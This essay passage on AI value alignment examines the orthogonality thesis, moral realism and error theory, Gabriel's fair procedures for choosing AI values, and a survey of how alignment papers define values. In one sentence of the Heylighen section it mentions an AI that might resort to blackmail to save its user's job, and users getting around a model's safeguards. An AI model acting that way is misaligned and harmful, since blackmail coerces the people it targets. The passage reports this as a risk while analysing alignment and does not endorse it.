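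The thesis is compatible with moral facts. The paperclip maker could know that killing people is wrong and not care, just as an atheist can know what a religion forbids without caring. So designers would have to make a machine care about moral facts as well as give it the ability to find them. Geach takes a similar view of people. He thinks the only relevant answer to "Why should I?" appeals to something the questioner wants. He argues that calling something a bad human act does bear on what people want, because nobody can avoid choosing how to act. This argument doesn't obviously apply to a robot, which isn't human. A standard such as "a good act for a household robot" would depend on what household robots are for, which their makers decide.

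Heylighen argues that intelligence can't be separated from values. An agent in the real world can't examine every possible course of action. Even chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, allows 30⁶⁰ (roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸) sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The agent needs values to pick out the few options that deserve attention. Language models learn to do this from human writing, and they absorb human values in the process. A model asked to complete "Killing innocent people is" will choose something like "morally wrong". Heylighen puts at zero the probability that a model asked to maximise paperclip production would propose using human flesh.

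The argument shows that an intelligent agent needs some values, but not that it needs good ones. Chess programs also examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, guided by a score for each position. Programmers have adapted them to a variant where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, and they play that well too. Putting the figure at zero is also overconfident. Heylighen himself accepts that users may get around a model's safeguards, and that an AI trying to save its user's job might resort to blackmail.

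Language models provide slight evidence for Bostrom's side. When Mazeika and colleagues had one model answer as Bernie Sanders and then as Donald Trump, the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated. Playing a role isn't the same as having a goal, so this is only suggestive. Bostrom's and Heylighen's positions may also be compatible, because Heylighen's conclusion is about systems trained on human writing, while Bostrom's thesis is about which agents are possible.

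Reasoning might still bring different goals closer together. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) treats moral realism and anti-realism as two ends of a spectrum, with values converging at the realist end and diverging at the other. The post describes an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree. This changes little for the utilitarian, but the egoist can no longer identify a single future self and may reasonably start to care about people who are partly the same person as them.

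A robot could literally face this problem. Suppose it cares only about its own battery, and an engineer copies its memory into a second robot. Their experiences then differ until they share only 60% of their memories. If the first robot counts the second as 60% itself, it values 10 units of charge for the second as much as 6 units of its own. It has become less selfish by correcting its idea of "itself". But it could also decide that "itself" means its own body, and stay as selfish as before.

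Convergence among reasoners would not prove realism. They might agree because they started with similar values, and the result could depend on what counts as ideal reasoning.

### Checking for a dog and checking for good

Campolo and one of his readers argued about this in the comments on his January 2023 account of human values. Campolo had said that if he had to choose, he would definitely choose realism. The reader asked what information people convey by calling something good. The word "dog" refers to patterns in a shared world, so two people who disagree about whether there is a dog in the house can go and look, and they will usually end up agreeing. The reader couldn't see what people could check in the same way to settle a disagreement about whether something is good.

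Campolo replied that much the same account works for "good" and "bad", though agreement may be harder to reach. Researchers already classify emotions by valence, and they may one day be able to tell from a person's brain state whether they feel good or bad. He added that very few moral philosophers think people should cause as much suffering as possible.

The reader accepted that feelings are brain states that someone can verify, such as a person's liking for chocolate. But the reader saw no argument that could show it was *correct* for anyone else to care about those feelings. In the robot's case, a brain scan could show that a scald feels terrible to the toddler, much as a look around the house could show that there is a dog, but not that the robot ought to prevent the scald.

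Campolo did not want to rest his case on agreement, since many people once agreed that slavery was acceptable. He also pointed out that physicists disagree about parts of quantum mechanics, yet no one concludes that quantum mechanics is a matter of opinion. The reader answered that what matters is whatever makes agreement a sign of being correct. This seems to be the stronger point, because physicists who disagree can often run an experiment whose result neither side controls, and Campolo didn't name an equivalent for the claim that one should care about others' pain.

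As a fallback, he wanted an AI to find the step from "bad for me" to "bad for others" as sensible as many people do. Designers might achieve that even if there were no moral facts. The machine would then reason in a human way, but this wouldn't show that the reasoning is right.

### If there is nothing to find

Some philosophers, known as error theorists, think that moral judgements are mostly false. They argue that people who call an act morally wrong are trying to refer to a special property that isn't part of the natural world, and that no such property exists. Pigden, who holds this view and largely follows the philosopher J. L. Mackie, compares the property to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. The idea of phlogiston made sense, but the substance didn't exist. Pigden would still keep morality as a useful or even indispensable fiction.

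An error theorist can still say that a robot is mistaken, in an ordinary sense, if it rates a scalded child +20. The parents require the robot to keep their child safe, and a robot that rates a scald as good fails that requirement, just as a leaking kettle fails as a kettle. The error theorist gives up only the claim that the parents' requirement is itself correct.

Ordinary factual mistakes also explain much of what was wrong with witch hunts. The accused had not cursed anyone's crops, and an agent in 1500 could have pointed this out without knowing any moral facts. Slavery is a harder case for the error theorist, because a slaveholder could have known most of the relevant facts and still approved of it.

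The reader who raised the dog comparison had earlier predicted that an AI would take the sceptical view. It would decide that the question of what is worth doing made no sense and replace it with "what do I want to do?" Campolo expected it to become morally uncertain instead, and said that its conclusions would depend on its learning algorithm, training environment and initial biases. Campolo's prediction is plausible, but it weakens the hope that such an agent would find moral facts if they exist.

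Finding no moral facts wouldn't give a machine a reason to rate everything 0. Wilson, a philosopher who imagines a society that has given up moral judgements because it believes there are no moral facts, shows why. If the world contains no values, regarding it without judgement can't be more correct than regarding it with judgement. A rating of 0 for the scald would need as much justification as −20. The robot would still need ratings to act on, and they would have to come from what people require of it.

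### A fair way to choose

Designers have to give a household robot ratings before philosophers settle these questions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that they can. He points out that in practice people can align a machine only with somebody's beliefs about value, not with value itself. Even if supporters of a moral theory knew it was true, they couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning. Building the theory into powerful machines would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles rather than for the true theory.

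He considers three ways. The first is to look for principles that people already accept for different reasons, such as human rights. One person may support them because life is sacred, and another because they promote welfare. But agreement on a word can hide disagreement about what it requires. A review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines found that the guidelines were converging on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but interpreted them differently. Africa and South and Central America were also underrepresented.

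Another way, which comes from Rawls, is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. Someone who might turn out to be either the visitor or the toddler would probably accept slower tea if it kept the kettle out of the toddler's reach. Gabriel thinks that people choosing this way would want AI to be safe and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. He also suggests, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control. Because this is a thought experiment, somebody has to work out what the imaginary people would choose.

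The remaining way is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by voting and discussion. Here Gabriel cites a line of mathematical results, beginning with Condorcet in the eighteenth century, which show that reasonable rules for combining rankings can conflict. A household of three could run into the problem when deciding where the robot should leave the kettle:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
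|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Cupboard | Back of worktop | Front of worktop |
| Grandparent | Back of worktop | Front of worktop | Cupboard |
| Teenager | Front of worktop | Cupboard | Back of worktop |

Two of the three prefer the cupboard to the back of the worktop, two prefer the back of the worktop to the front, and two prefer the front to the cupboard. So whichever place the robot chooses, a majority would prefer another.

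Fairness is itself a value, so a critic can say that Gabriel has brought in his own moral standard. He does assume that people are free and equal, and someone who rejects that has no reason to accept his procedures. His answer to the designers' power is therefore political, in that it gives the people who live with the machine a say in its ratings without claiming that the result is true. This is a good answer for a robot whose ratings stay fixed, but it is less complete for an agent like Campolo's, which may later reason its way to different values, because people then need to know whether those changes are discoveries or faults.

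Engineers can also restrict the choice of values before anyone votes, through the training method they use. Gabriel notes that reinforcement learning, which maximises a total reward, suits moral theories that maximise a total good. It suits rights much less well, because a right is supposed to hold however much others would gain from breaking it. If a scald counts as −20 and a cup of tea as +2, eleven cups of tea outweigh scalding a child. Designers could add a rule against scalding, but Gabriel reports that the most promising methods for this need the rule to be fully specified in advance and tend to follow it only approximately.

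### What researchers mean by "values"

Smart and colleagues examined whether research on making AI follow human values says what values are. They began with four influential papers, collected 576 that cited them, and kept the 94 most relevant and most cited that dealt seriously with values. Two annotators then answered a list of questions about each paper.

| Finding | Share of papers |
|---|---|
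| Neither defined nor described values | 79% |
| Used preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Treated values as measurable | 90% |
| Did not say which group's values the AI should follow | 91% |

The choice of starting papers probably raised the figure for preferences, since three of the four have titles about learning from human preferences or feedback. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement between annotators at around 85%, but their figures for individual questions average about 70%. The annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.22. The 79% is therefore a rough estimate, though a large error would still leave many papers without a definition.

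Treating preferences as values assumes, without discussion, that what people prefer is good. Gabriel gives reasons to doubt this. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, or want to see others fail, and those who have had few opportunities may have learned to want little. A robot that learned only from a household's choices could adopt all of these preferences.

Some researchers deliberately leave the question for later. Smart and colleagues quote one paper that assumes a superhuman AI researcher can be aligned well enough to avoid catastrophe without first solving the philosophy of human values. Another paper, on training GPT-3 to follow instructions, is unusually specific about whose preferences it used. The researchers fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the hired labellers and themselves, and did not call these human values.
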